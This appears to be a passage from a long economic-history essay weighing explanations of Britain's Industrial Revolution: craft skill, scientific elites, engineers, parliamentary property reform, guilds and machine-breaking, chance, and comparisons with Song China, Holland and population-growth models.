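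Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011), in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, argue that Britain led because it had so many craftsmen who could adapt and improve new inventions. Much of their knowledge was tacit, gained through experience and hard to write down. Furnace workers, for example, learned over many years how their local coal behaved. The French government spent heavily on copying British steel, but French makers could not produce it at a consistent quality.

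People therefore had to move for such skills to spread. A witness told Parliament in 1825 that 15,000 to 20,000 English workers were living in France, though modern historians think the number was smaller. Others had gone much earlier. The English clockmaker Henry Sully was working in Paris in the 1720s, and a Birmingham button manufacturer set up an ironware factory in France in 1756. These cases show that Britain's reputation for skill was older than its factories. Mokyr (2021) attributes the skill mainly to apprenticeship.

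Science still contributed indirectly. Robert Hooke and Christiaan Huygens worked on the balance spring as part of the search for a clock that would keep time at sea. The spring made accurate watches possible, and watchmakers then learned to cut the small gears that textile machines needed. John Smeaton improved water wheels through careful experiment rather than theory. Koschnick's results are consistent with this, since practical works gained more from theory when they also used the language of precise measurement.

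But this reply requires giving up part of the original argument. France had better theorists of machines and better engineering textbooks than Britain, so Britain's lead cannot have come from superior science. Mokyr agrees, saying that most advances in the late eighteenth century came from clever engineers who used science only occasionally. Chemistry, electricity and metallurgy depended much more on science after 1850. As engineers wrote more of their knowledge down in textbooks, Britain's advantage in tacit skill mattered less and other countries caught up.

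### Mechanical skill in the English counties

Kelly and colleagues test the importance of craftsmen by comparing 41 English counties. There are no full records of mechanical skill in the eighteenth century, so they use the 1851 census and count men over 60 who were mechanics or toolmakers. Most such men had begun their apprenticeships in the 1790s. The study assigns them to the counties where they were born, and relates their share of each county's older men to the share of all men who worked in textiles in 1831:

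log textile share = constant + 2.0 × log skill − 6.1 × log wage + 0.8 × log market access + a term for latitude

The wage is what farm labourers earned in the 1760s. Market access measures spending power in and near the county. According to these estimates, a county with 10% more mechanics and toolmakers had about 21% more of its men in textiles, and a county with 10% higher wages had about 44% fewer. The equation accounts for 70% of the variation between counties. The estimates are imprecise, however, because there are only 41 counties. The true coefficient for skill could plausibly lie between 1 and 3, and the coefficient for wages between −2 and −10.

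Gloucestershire and West Yorkshire illustrate the pattern. Gloucestershire dominated the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics. West Yorkshire had many, and by 1851 its factories had taken over the trade.

The mechanics may have been there because of the mills. Arkwright's first factories were twenty years old when these men began their training, and the census recorded their jobs half a century after that. Kelly and colleagues therefore predict skill from the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780. Fees should have been low where many skilled metalworkers competed for apprentices. This gives a higher estimate for skill, 3.2, but also a wider range, from about 1 to 5.4. The method works only if fees were connected with textiles solely through skill. A county with an old metal trade could have had low fees and also other advantages,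 such as merchants with distant customers.

The results for other industries partly support the argument. Mechanical skill does not predict employment in shoemaking, clothing, food or woodworking, where techniques had hardly changed. But it does not predict employment in metals either. Metalworking grew near coal and in the West Midlands, where people had done it for centuries.

The published version, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2023), reaches the same result and finds that literacy, banks and nearness to coal explain little. Coal may still have mattered by supporting the metal trades, since in the 2020 version a county twice as far from coal had between a fifth and a quarter fewer mechanics. Comparing counties with the same amount of skill hides any such benefit, so the study is weak evidence against the fuel argument in general.

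It is stronger evidence against a simple version of Allen's theory, in which machines appear wherever labour costs most. But Allen compares countries. High British wages could have made machines profitable, and mill owners could then have run them in the parts of Britain where wages were lowest.

### Readers of the *Encyclopédie*

Average education seems to have mattered little in the Industrial Revolution. Britain did not lead Europe in schooling, and Scandinavia, where almost everyone could read by 1800, industrialised late. Mokyr argues that progress depended on a small minority. He estimates from the 1851 census that Britain had only around 8,000 mechanics and toolmakers in the early nineteenth century.

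He also points out that a small difference in average ability between populations can produce a large difference in the number of exceptionally able people. Suppose ability follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Raising the mean by 1% increases the number of people above 140 by about half. This might explain how slightly better food gave Britain many more outstanding craftsmen, though nobody has measured the ability of eighteenth-century workers in this way.

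*Human Capital and Industrialization* (Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2014) offers better evidence that such a minority mattered. It uses more than 7,000 subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a French collection of scientific and technical knowledge, to estimate how many people in each of 193 cities took an interest in science. Cities with more subscribers per person did not have higher literacy, so the study can separate the influence of an educated elite from that of ordinary schooling.

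Cities with more subscribers grew faster between 1750 and 1850, and the relationship was stronger than before 1750. Soldiers from areas with many subscribers were no taller than others before 1750 but were taller after 1820, which suggests higher incomes. Literate areas were richer, but literacy in the eighteenth century did not predict later growth.

The same study covers more than 14,000 French firms between 1839 and 1847. Squicciarini and Voigtländer use British patents to identify industries in which technology was changing quickly. Firms in these industries were more productive where there had been more subscribers, but firms in traditional industries were not. If subscribers had simply lived in prosperous places, firms in both kinds of industry should have been more productive there.

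Subscribers were often rich, so wealth rather than knowledge might explain the result. Squicciarini and Voigtländer use the number of noble families as a measure of wealth and find that it predicts growth only in cities that also had many subscribers. This makes a pure effect of wealth unlikely, although the measure misses rich merchants without titles. They do not claim that the *Encyclopédie* made anyone an industrialist. Cities with scientific societies before 1750 later had more subscribers, so subscriptions mostly show where interested people already lived. Culture, geography or institutions might explain why they lived there.

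### Engineers between science and the workshop

In 1818 the engineer Henry Robinson Palmer described his profession as mediating between "the Philosopher and the working Mechanic". Hanlon's patent records suggest that engineers were productive in this role. They took out an average of 2.07 patents each between 1700 and 1849, compared with 1.52 for all inventors. Their share of famous Britons in science and technology also rose, from almost nothing among people born before 1750 to more than 20% among those born in the early nineteenth century.

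Hanlon compares the same inventors over time and finds that they produced about 0.25 more patents a year after they began to call themselves engineers, a large increase on an average of 0.32. But Hanlon knows their occupations only from their patents, so everyone has at least one patent in the year he or she first appears as an engineer, which can inflate the estimate. Leaving out that year reduces the increase to 0.07. Hanlon expects the true figure to lie between the two.

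The effect of engineers on national growth depends on φ, which measures how much existing knowledge helps produce new knowledge. Hanlon builds on a 1990 model by the economist Paul Romer, in which φ is 1, so specialists who make research more productive raise growth permanently. If φ is below 1, they raise it only temporarily unless their number keeps growing. The number of engineers in Britain did grow, so the patent data are consistent with both cases.

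### A cause of industry or only of its location

Like the local studies of wartime recruitment and slavery wealth, the county study cannot measure the effect on the whole country. Every English county had the same patent law and access to the same scientific books, so the comparison leaves out their influence. West Yorkshire gained woollen workers as Gloucestershire lost them, so skill could have had a large effect on each county but a much smaller one on England. Kelly and colleagues reject the conclusion that low wages and mechanical skill caused the Industrial Revolution, which they describe as a long process that could have gone differently.

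The French evidence is also limited because many of the techniques that French firms used had come from Britain. The study shows that an educated elite helped a country adopt inventions. This is useful evidence about catch-up industrialisation, and it fits later cases such as Japan, where translators made foreign technical books available. It is weaker evidence about whether France would have developed the techniques alone.

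Hanlon comes closer to explaining the British case, because engineers became important inventors in Britain decades before anything similar happened in France. The studies of printed books also track changes over time, but only in England. If the feedback between science and technology also became positive in France around 1740, that feedback cannot explain why Britain industrialised first, though it could help explain why Europe industrialised before the rest of the world.

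Mokyr treats Britain's lead over France and Europe's lead over the rest of the world as separate questions. In his example, an Italian, a German and a Frenchman did most of the work on air pressure that preceded Newcomen's engine, and British metalworkers made the engine practical. Craft skill can therefore explain much of Britain's lead over France but little of Europe's lead over the rest of the world. Europe's lead matters more for independent recurrence, because a society on its own would have needed both the experiments and the metalworkers. France had excellent scientists but fewer skilled mechanics, so it would have been a good test of whether science alone was enough, but British machines and mechanics arrived before the question could be settled.

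## Political institutions and resistance to new techniques

Economists who think that England's political institutions helped it industrialise may mean different things. A government can protect property from seizure by the ruler, change old property rights that stop people from using land in better ways, or let people introduce new machines and ideas over the objections of those who would lose by them. These aims may conflict, since a landowner with absolute property rights can block a canal.

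### Secure property and the Revolution of 1688

In 1688 William of Orange, the head of state of the Dutch Republic, invaded England at the invitation of seven aristocrats, and King James II fled. After this Glorious Revolution, Parliament met every year and controlled taxation. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) argue that the government could now make promises that people believed.

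A king who borrows money can refuse to repay it. Fear of losing his credit may deter him, but less so when he is desperate for money in wartime. Suppose he owes £1 million, and being able to borrow in future is worth £100,000 a year to him. If he discounts the future at 5% a year, that ability is worth £2 million in total (£100,000 ÷ 0.05), so he repays. If he might lose his throne and therefore discounts the future at 20%, it is worth only £500,000, so he defaults.

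The early Stuart kings treated lenders badly. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest, then kept the money and made the lenders renew the loan every year. They were not repaid until 1628. After 1688 the Crown could not change the terms of a loan without Parliament, which represented the kind of people who lent. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on each long-term loan. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, handled the government's loans and depended on the interest, so a government that stopped paying would have damaged its own main source of credit.

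Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, or from 2–3% of national income to about 40%. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in 1693 to 3% in 1731. North and Weingast infer that private property in general had become safer and that this encouraged investment. They acknowledge that they lack the data to test this fully, and that England might have prospered under the Stuarts too, though they think it would have done so more slowly.

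The fall in interest rates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the loans at 14% date from an expensive war and those at 3% from peacetime. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt*, find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the Revolution and moved together with Dutch rates. They also find that Britain paid no less than European countries that gave property less protection. Rates in London had been falling before 1688. In *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, Sussman finds that the city's government paid 3.5 percentage points less by the end of the century than at the start, and that most of the decline followed a similar pattern in Amsterdam. The English constitution therefore cannot explain most of the decline.

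The amount of debt is better evidence, since no earlier English government had borrowed on anything like this scale. But the government spent the money mainly on war, so its new credit does much more to explain how Britain defeated France than why manufacturers invested in machines.

Hodgson (2016), in *1688 and all that*, doubts that property was insecure before 1688. Wealthy English landowners had had fairly secure rights since the thirteenth century. A well-known study of medieval defaults and confiscations lists only four English examples, all between 1290 and 1340, and the victims were Jews and Italian lenders. Henry VIII later seized the monasteries' land and Charles II defaulted on his debts in 1672, but English kings did such things less often than many rulers on the Continent. Trade and industry already produced over a third of national income in 1688, and their share rose only slightly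 in the next seventy years.

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the Glorious Revolution removed the main obstacle to growth. Productivity growth most likely began around 1600, and Steinsson, one of the economists who estimated that date, concludes that any political change behind it must have come earlier. He suggests the Reformation or the growing security of English farmers' tenure. In Broadberry's figures, income per person grew more slowly in the half-century after 1700 than in the half-century before.

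### Atlantic trade and limits on kings

Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *The Rise of Europe*, start earlier, in 1500, and treat the Revolution partly as a result of economic change. Atlantic trade made some merchants very rich. In England and the Netherlands, where rulers were already fairly weak, much of the profit went to merchants outside the court, who used it to fight for limits on royal power. In Spain and Portugal the Crown controlled the trade, so it and its allies took the profits and had no wish to change the system.

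The study counts Britain, France, the Netherlands, Portugal and Spain as Atlantic traders. The share of their people living in towns of more than 5,000 rose from 10.1% in 1500 to 24.5% in 1850, compared with a rise from 11.4% to 17% in the rest of western Europe. To test the role of politics, Acemoglu and his co-authors score the limits on each country's ruler in 1400 and 1500 on a scale from 1, for no regular limits, to 7. For an Atlantic trader, their equation is roughly

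share in towns = country effect + year effect + b × trade + c × trade × early limits on the ruler

Trade is the logarithm of the number of Atlantic voyages a year, and it rose by 3.74 between 1500 and 1800. They estimate c at 0.021. A country that started with a score of 3, such as the Netherlands, would have gained 15.7 percentage points more than a country that started with a score of 1 (0.021 × 2 × 3.74 = 0.157).

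Trade was probably too small to have this effect directly, since western Europe's trade in goods with the rest of the world was less than 4% of its income before 1800. But there are only five Atlantic traders, so the result depends heavily on how Britain and the Netherlands differed from the other three, and they differed in many ways besides politics. The study also does not explain industrialisation. Acemoglu and colleagues leave open why the Dutch industrialised late despite having both Atlantic trade and limited government, while Germany industrialised with little Atlantic trade. They suspect that government by a small group of rich merchants may eventually have held industry back.

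### The power to reorganise property

Hodgson thinks the real problem with English property was that too many people had rights over the same land. Rich families commonly held their estates under a strict settlement, which kept the estate whole for future heirs by preventing the living owner from selling or mortgaging it. In many villages, farmers worked narrow strips scattered across open fields and grazed their animals together, so a farmer who wanted to sow turnips in the fallow year had to keep out the neighbours' sheep.

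In *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* (2026), an article in the magazine *Works in Progress*, Kara Dimitruk and Ben Southwood argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 mattered because it gave England a legislature able to untangle these rights. They write that earlier kings often sent Parliament home before it had finished its business. Sessions averaged 57 working days between 1660 and 1689 and more than 100 afterwards. Parliament passed about 25 acts a session before the Revolution, 50–75 in the decades after it, and eventually 200. In Dimitruk's own research, *I Intend Therefore to Prorogue* (2018) finds that the Revolution removed political barriers to changing property rights, and *Glorious Revolution and Access to Parliament* shows that more families from the lesser gentry brought bills afterwards.

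| Type of act | Problem | Remedy | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate | Owners could not sell, mortgage or grant long leases | Permission for one family to do so | 3,233 acts, 1689–1830 |
| Enclosure | Scattered strips and shared grazing | Separate, consolidated farms | 3,682 acts, 1600–1815, nearly all after 1688 |
| Turnpike | Nobody had the money or motive to repair roads | A local trust that could charge tolls | 20,000 miles of road by 1840 |

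The restrictions could be wasteful. In 1829 a barrister described a client who had inherited an estate in 1762, at the age of eleven, without the right to cut timber. Nobody had cut any for 67 years, and nearly all the old trees had rotted. An estate act could lift such restrictions. In 1695 the Duke of Bedford's family obtained one to build a dock at Rotherhithe, near London, and finished the dock five years later.

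Enclosure originally needed the consent of every landowner. Parliament later accepted 90% support in the 1740s, 80% in the 1750s and 75% towards the end of the century. If twenty people own land in a village and each independently has a 5% chance of objecting, the chance that all twenty agree is 0.95^20, or 36%, while the chance that at least sixteen (80%) agree is over 99%. The lower thresholds harmed those who were forced to give up their rights, and some villagers lost access to common land without adequate compensation.

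Roads and rivers had a problem of their own. Timber merchants on one stretch of the Rhine had to pay about twenty separate tolls. To see why this is so harmful, suppose that 100 boats a month would use a river with no tolls, and that each shilling of toll drives one boat away. A single owner would charge 50 shillings, keep 50 boats and collect 2,500 shillings. If twenty owners each set a toll, an owner who charges t collects

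t × (100 − total toll)

This is greatest when t equals 100 minus the total toll. With twenty equal tolls, t is 100 ÷ 21, or about 4.8 shillings. The total toll is then about 95 shillings, fewer than five boats remain, and the twenty owners together collect only about 450 shillings. Everyone loses because each owner sets a toll without considering how much revenue it takes from the others.

England avoided this by forbidding local governments to charge tolls, but its roads were terrible as a result. Turnpike trusts gave one body responsibility for a whole road and the money to improve it. Dimitruk and Southwood report that carrying a ton of goods one mile by road cost 1.2 shillings in 1700 and 0.7 shillings in 1800, after adjusting for prices. River transport cost only 0.12 shillings even in 1700, and by 1750 improvement schemes had nearly doubled the length of navigable river.

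The best evidence that such acts worked comes from farming. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022), in *The economic effects of the English Parliamentary enclosures*, study every enclosure act between 1750 and 1830. Enclosed parishes might have had better land to begin with, so they use a feature of the parliamentary process to isolate differences in enclosure unrelated to the quality of farming. They find that enclosure raised crop yields and made land ownership more unequal. Bogart and Richardson (2009) find that estate acts are correlated with urban growth and economic development, but the growth may have prompted the acts, since landowners near a growing town had the most to gain from building on their fields.

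Hodgson notes that acts reorganising land became common only after about 1750, so Parliament had this power for sixty years before people made much use of it. The most likely explanation is that growing trade gave landowners a reason to ask for changes, which then allowed trade to grow further. If so, the Glorious Revolution helped growth but did not start it by itself.

Other countries industrialised without changing their land law first. Dimitruk and Southwood note that Germany kept its version of the strict settlement until 1919 and did not consolidate its scattered fields until after the Second World War. By then Germany had been a leading industrial power for decades. This weakens the claim that a country must reorganise its farmland before it can industrialise, at least if it can copy techniques from abroad and import food.

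### Guilds and machine breakers

Guilds were associations of craftsmen that controlled who could practise a trade in a town, and often how. Members who had spent years learning a technique had good reason to oppose a machine that replaced it. Many German towns banned the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once, and the Holy Roman Emperor backed them with a wider ban in the late seventeenth century.

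English guilds had lost most of their power by the eighteenth century. Palladium's *Institutional Reforms Built the British Empire* (2022) says they served mainly as social networks by then. Manchester and Birmingham grew without guilds strong enough to keep newcomers out. However, the historian S. R. Epstein argued that guilds also trained apprentices and helped techniques spread. If he was right, Britain benefited from weak guilds only because its apprenticeships survived without them.

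Mokyr and Nye take up the economist Mancur Olson's explanation for why such groups had so little influence. The civil wars of the 1640s and the Revolution of 1688 left England with a strong national government over a large territory. A guild might dominate a town council, but its members were a tiny minority of the country and had to compete with every other interest for Parliament's attention.

Large industries could still win protection from Parliament. In 1721 it banned most printed cotton cloth to please wool and silk producers, and it did not lift the ban on British-made cottons until 1774.

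Workers who could not win in Parliament sometimes attacked the machines. A crowd destroyed Hargreaves's jennies in 1768, and rioters burned one of Arkwright's mills in 1779. Lancashire magistrates responded that the machines had benefited the country and that destroying them would only drive them abroad. Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites broke knitting frames in the Midlands and cloth-finishing machines in Yorkshire. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813.

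Britain's acceptance of new techniques involved a good deal of violence against workers who resisted them. These workers had real grievances, since machines could destroy the value of a skill within a few years, and most of the workers had no vote.

The historian Jeff Horn argues that the French state was less able than the British state to protect machine owners. Crowds in Normandy wrecked spinning machines in 1789, and after the Revolution French officials had to take popular anger more seriously. This may have discouraged later investment, but it cannot explain why France had so few jennies before 1789. Allen's figures suggest that jennies were less profitable in France anyway. Nobody has measured how many machines Britain would have lost without soldiers to protect them.

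### Political fragmentation and Mokyr's four conditions

Opposition to new ideas can also come from rulers and churches. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr lists four conditions that help a society produce useful knowledge:

- Talented people have incentives to innovate, and nobody threatens them for being eccentric or challenging accepted views.
- Ideas compete in an open market that no single authority dominates.
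- Creative people can move to wherever they will be most productive.
- The government is neither too controlling nor too absent.

Mokyr thinks Europe increasingly met these conditions between 1450 and 1750. Its division into many competing states helped, because a ruler who drove out inventors or scholars might lose them to a rival. Denis Papin, a French Protestant, did his work on steam in England and Germany after he left France. The Lancashire magistrates had the same kind of competition in mind when they worried about losing machines to other countries.

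Fragmentation also brought terrible wars. Mokyr calls it a knife-edge problem, and counts only 60 to 70 years between 1500 and 2000 in which Europe had no major conflict. Fragmentation also cannot explain why Britain industrialised before France or the German states, which belonged to the same competitive system. It more plausibly explains why no single authority could stop new ideas throughout Europe, but Europe is only one case, so it is hard to separate the effect of fragmentation from that of everything else Europeans had in common.

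Mokyr also worries that institutions may now adapt too slowly. In the past they usually adjusted to new technology, but slowly, and he compares them to species that can survive a gradual change in their environment but not a sudden one. Britain's Parliament, for example, kept the apprenticeship rules of 1563 until 1814, half a century after Hargreaves built the jenny. The delay did little harm because employers in new trades had long ignored the rules, but a society that enforced its laws more strictly might have suffered more.

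### French reforms in Germany

The ideal test of whether established privileges held back growth would be to remove them in some places at random and leave them in others. The French occupation of parts of Germany after 1792 came closer to this than most events in history. The French abolished guilds and noble privileges there and introduced equality before the law. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Daron Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni and colleagues compare these territories with the rest of Germany. France chose the territories mainly for military and political reasons, so it is less likely that they were reformed because they were already about to grow.

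According to the study, towns grew faster in the occupied territories, especially after 1850, and the delay suggests that the reforms prepared these places for industrial techniques that arrived later.

The historians Michael Kopsidis and Daniel Bromley reject this interpretation. They object that German governments carried out important reforms of their own, and think coal explains the pattern better. Prussia, for example, began to abolish serfdom in 1807 and opened most trades to newcomers soon afterwards. The Ruhr, which became Germany's greatest industrial region, lies in the west, where French influence was strongest. Its coal became much more valuable as railways and steelmaking spread after 1850. The delay therefore fits either explanation, and the two are difficult to tell apart with so few territories to compare.

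The study concerns catch-up industrialisation, since the Germans could get machines from Britain. If it is right, an outside power can speed up the adoption of new techniques by removing privileges. Japan's own government did the same after 1868.

Of these political explanations, the power to reorganise property has the best evidence. Thousands of the acts survive, the enclosure study isolates an effect on crop yields, and transport became much cheaper. Secure property cannot explain the timing of growth, because England had a good measure of it for centuries beforehand, though it may well have been necessary. Tolerance of new techniques may matter more for lasting growth, because each new generation of machines threatens people who earn their living from the old one. But the evidence for it is mostly episodes like the Luddite riots, which show that a government could have stopped particular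 machines, not how much growth would have been lost.

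## Whether it would have happened without Britain

Eighteenth-century Britain had accessible coal, expensive labour, skilled mechanics and a Parliament that could reorganise property, all at the same time. This makes it hard to tell which of them were necessary for the Industrial Revolution, or how much later another country would have industrialised if Britain had not.

### What one case can show

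Suppose there are only four possible conditions, each of which a country either has or lacks. There are then 16 possible combinations. Sustained growth without an example to copy has begun only in Britain, which had all four. Growth there might have required all four conditions or only one, and the British record would look the same.

Crafts (1975), in *Industrial Revolution in England and France*, a paper that became a well-known article in 1977, writes the problem as an equation:

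date of the breakthrough = a + b₁ × condition 1 + b₂ × condition 2 + … + chance

Each b measures how much a condition hastens or delays the breakthrough. To estimate several of them, we would need many countries that industrialised independently. Some features of Britain that historians praise may have delayed the breakthrough. Because of the last term, two countries with identical conditions could make the breakthrough at very different dates.

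Comparisons can still rule out some explanations. Belgium had coal for centuries before it had factories, so coal alone was not enough. Comparisons between English counties or French cities can show what affected the location of industry. Showing that a condition was necessary is much harder, because later countries that industrialised without some of Britain's advantages could copy British machines.

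### Britain and France

Crafts argues that invention is partly luck, because inventors search without knowing when they will succeed. British ironmasters began looking for a way to make wrought iron with coal in the 1730s, and it took them half a century to find one. A country with worse prospects can therefore succeed first. Crafts compares this to the small club Walsall's 2–0 win over Arsenal in the 1932–33 football season, which doesn't show that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches.

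Suppose that Britain had a 0.3% chance of a breakthrough each year and France had a 0.2% chance. If we ignore the tiny chance of a tie, the probability that Britain comes first is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2), or 60%, and the probability that France comes first is 40%.

The fact that Britain was first is therefore weak evidence that its conditions were better. Someone who initially thought Britain and France equally likely to be the country with the higher chance of a breakthrough should now be only 60% confident that it was Britain. Yet the chance that at least one of them would have a breakthrough within two centuries is 63%. We might be able to explain why a breakthrough came in a certain period without being able to explain why it came in Britain, and Crafts thinks historians often confuse these questions.

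He also doubts that Britain was clearly ahead beforehand. The table shows some of the estimates he takes from Rostow.

| | France, 1700 | France, 1780 | Britain, 1700 | Britain, 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Share living in towns | 17% | 22% | 17% | 24% |
| Iron output, thousand tons | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Cotton used, million pounds | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
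| Foreign trade, £ million | 9 | 22 | 13 | 23 |
| Income per person, 1700 = 100 | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

French income grew about as fast as British income, and French iron and cotton production grew faster. France also granted more patents than England in the first half of the century, and French inventors came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. But Britain was ahead per person. In 1780 it used 0.82 pounds of cotton a head, compared with 0.43 in France, and its foreign trade per person was three times as large as France's.

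Crafts assumes that France would have had the first industrial revolution if its inventors had made the decisive machines first. Allen's later calculations cast doubt on this because they suggest that few French spinners would have gained by buying a spinning jenny.

Coke smelting, the steam engine, the flying shuttle, the jenny, the water frame and puddling were all British inventions. If Britain had had an independent 60% chance of being first to each, it would have been first to all six only about 5% of the time. Its advantage was probably larger than that.

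Crafts argues that one success makes the next more likely, so a country far ahead in 1790 need not have been the most likely leader in 1740. This could explain the run of textile machines, but coke smelting and steam came half a century earlier, in other industries. However, the list of inventions is biased, because we remember the ones that mattered in Britain. Adding chemical bleaching and the hot-air balloon would include some French successes.

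By 2014 Crafts was more willing to say that Britain had been well placed to industrialise early. He found this much easier to explain than why industrialisation began when it did, because none of Britain's advantages had changed remarkably just before then.

### Song China and the Dutch Republic

France and Britain shared books, scientists and craftsmen, so we can learn little about societies further away by comparing them. Goldstone's efflorescences are more useful for that. The table compares two of them with Britain. Its British row uses the estimates of Broadberry, who finds that GDP per person grew by 0.44% a year. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, calculates 0.39% from the annual figures of Broadberry's team.

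| Place and period | GDP per person, % a year | Population, % a year | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 980–1020 | 0.51 | 0.72 | GDP per person fell by 28% in a century |
| Holland, 1540s–1590s | 0.89 | 0.63 | GDP per person rose by 4% in two centuries |
| Britain, 1750s–1800s | 0.39–0.44 | 0.77 | Growth rose to 0.74% a year |

Nobody could pick out the future industrial country from the growth rates alone.

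The Chinese figures come from *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2021), which allows for errors of 5 to 15% in its estimates for a later dynasty. The 23% rise in Chinese income between 980 and 1020 is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Total output tripled between 980 and 1120, under the Northern Song dynasty.

Many techniques of the Industrial Revolution already existed in China. Ironmasters widely used coke in the eleventh century, and farmers had seed drills. The spinning wheel had arrived by the thirteenth century, and craftsmen later drove spinning machinery from a central power source. *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry and Zhai, 2025) finds that total factor productivity rose under the Northern Song, though only slightly.

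Population rose even faster than output. Quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam, fed many more people, which left less land for each person. Farming's share of output barely changed, from 70% in 980 to 71% in 1120. Income per person had already been falling for a century when invaders conquered northern China in the 1120s, so the invasion did not cause the decline, though it may have prevented a recovery.

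Broadberry and Zhai find no significant productivity growth in China for the next five hundred years. They cite the economist Justin Lin, who argues that Chinese inventions came from the experience of farmers and craftsmen, and that a unified, bureaucratic empire hindered the move to experimental science. Lin's argument agrees with Mokyr's account of why inventions stopped improving, but it is difficult to test with only one empire.

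Holland, the richest province of the Dutch Republic, prospered through shipping, fishing, wind-powered drainage and trade with the Baltic. Its shipbuilders designed a cargo ship with a tube-like hull that carried more in shallow water, and its herring crews gutted and salted their catch at sea. According to Goldstone, Holland's GDP per person rose by 56% between the 1540s and the 1590s while the population grew by 37%.

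These gains came from a single change in how people worked. Services rose from 48% of output in the 1540s to 65% in the 1560s, and the structure of the economy then changed little for two centuries. Once the new techniques had spread, population growth absorbed the remaining gains. Total output stopped growing after the 1640s, and British and French trade policies increasingly hurt Dutch merchants.

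The Dutch had limited government, high wages, good scientists, and energy from peat and wind, but they had no large cotton industry and had to import most of their coal. Their case is evidence against the idea that good institutions or high wages are enough, and the Chinese case is evidence against the idea that coal and ingenuity are. But neither case shows what would have happened if the society had gained one of the conditions it lacked.

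Goldstone thinks Britain was on the same path as Holland until about 1780. Britain's industrial output per person rose by 73% between 1650 and 1700, helped by a boom in exports of lighter woollen cloth, but by only 8.6% in the next half-century. He also thinks Broadberry's team greatly overestimates farm output after 1750. With lower figures for farm output, income per person grew by only 0.20% a year in the second half of the eighteenth century.

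Broadberry gives more weight to the fact that Britain kept its earlier gains. Goldstone replies that northern and central Italy was as rich in 1750 as in 1500 but had not grown in between. This is a good point, because a country can avoid decline for centuries without getting closer to industry.

Goldstone (2002), in *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history*, names three things that made Britain different: engines that ran on fossil fuel, experimental science, and craftsmen and entrepreneurs who understood basic mechanics. He thinks this combination was unlikely to have developed anywhere else. But the three were related, so the combination was less of a coincidence, at least in Europe, than it would have been if they were unrelated. If they were unrelated and each had a 10% chance of appearing in an advanced society, only one such society in a thousand would have all three. Continental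 scientists did most of the work on air pressure that preceded Newcomen's engine, and they would have done it without Britain.

### Population and ideas

Other economists think that growth was bound to speed up somewhere. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an invention costs the same however many people use it. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so productivity, A, grows faster in a larger population:

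growth of A = g × population

Here g is the research productivity of each person. Kremer also assumes a Malthusian economy. If α again measures how strongly output depends on land, a 1% rise in A eventually raises population by about 1/α%. Therefore

growth of population = (g ÷ α) × population

With ordinary compound growth, the rate stays the same as the population gets larger. In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

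The historical record roughly fits. World population grew about 225-fold, from about 4 million in 10,000 BC to 900 million in 1800, while its annual growth rate rose about 128-fold, from 0.0045% to 0.58%. The earliest figures are little better than guesses, but nobody seriously doubts that growth accelerated. The acceleration ended in the 1960s, which Kremer attributes to richer families tending to have fewer children.

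The acceleration also doesn't require earlier ideas to make new ones easier to find. If each invention adds only a fixed amount to A (the case φ = 0 in the idea production function) and land's share is one-third, doubling the population still raises the population growth rate by about 59%.

Kremer also uses a natural experiment, which Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* describes. Rising seas at the end of the last Ice Age, about 12,000 years ago, separated the Old World, the Americas and Australia. By 1500 the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania, which the sea had cut off from Australia, came last.

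This is reasonable evidence that small, isolated populations advance slowly, though there are very few cases, and the Old World also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. But Britain, France and China all belonged to the Old World, so the comparison cannot show whether one of them would have industrialised without the others.

Oded Galor and David Weil's unified growth theory (2000) explains how faster invention could lead to lasting growth in income. In their model, too, a larger population brings faster technical change. At first the change is too slow to make schooling worthwhile, and parents who become richer have more children. Once technology changes quickly enough to make schooling worthwhile, parents have fewer children and educate them better. *Biogeography and Economic Development* (2002) describes this as a switch from "child quantity" to "child quality". Education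 then speeds up technical change, and slower population growth allows income to rise, so the economy escapes stagnation without any outside event.

The theory fits British history only in part. Population growth sped up during industrialisation, and families became smaller late in the nineteenth century. But ordinary schooling seems to have mattered little in the early factories, and French families began to have fewer children about a century before British ones, although France industrialised later. The theory is more convincing about why incomes kept rising after 1870 than about why they began to rise.

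*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Charles Jones, 2001) simulates an economy in which a growing population produces more ideas, which in turn support a larger population. Inventors receive a share of output, and a larger share draws more people into research. In the simulation, the rise in this share is the most important cause of the transition to modern growth, so the timing of the transition depends on institutions such as patents as well as on population.

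Nobody knows what share inventors received in 1300 or 1700, so an economist has to choose values. Values that make the simulation resemble history will also put the transition at about the right date. Galor and Weil's model has a similar weakness, because its timing depends on how fast technology must change before parents pay for schooling. The models show how population growth could have led to an industrial revolution, but their dates are not evidence that it had to come when it did.

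### Whether more people meant more useful ideas

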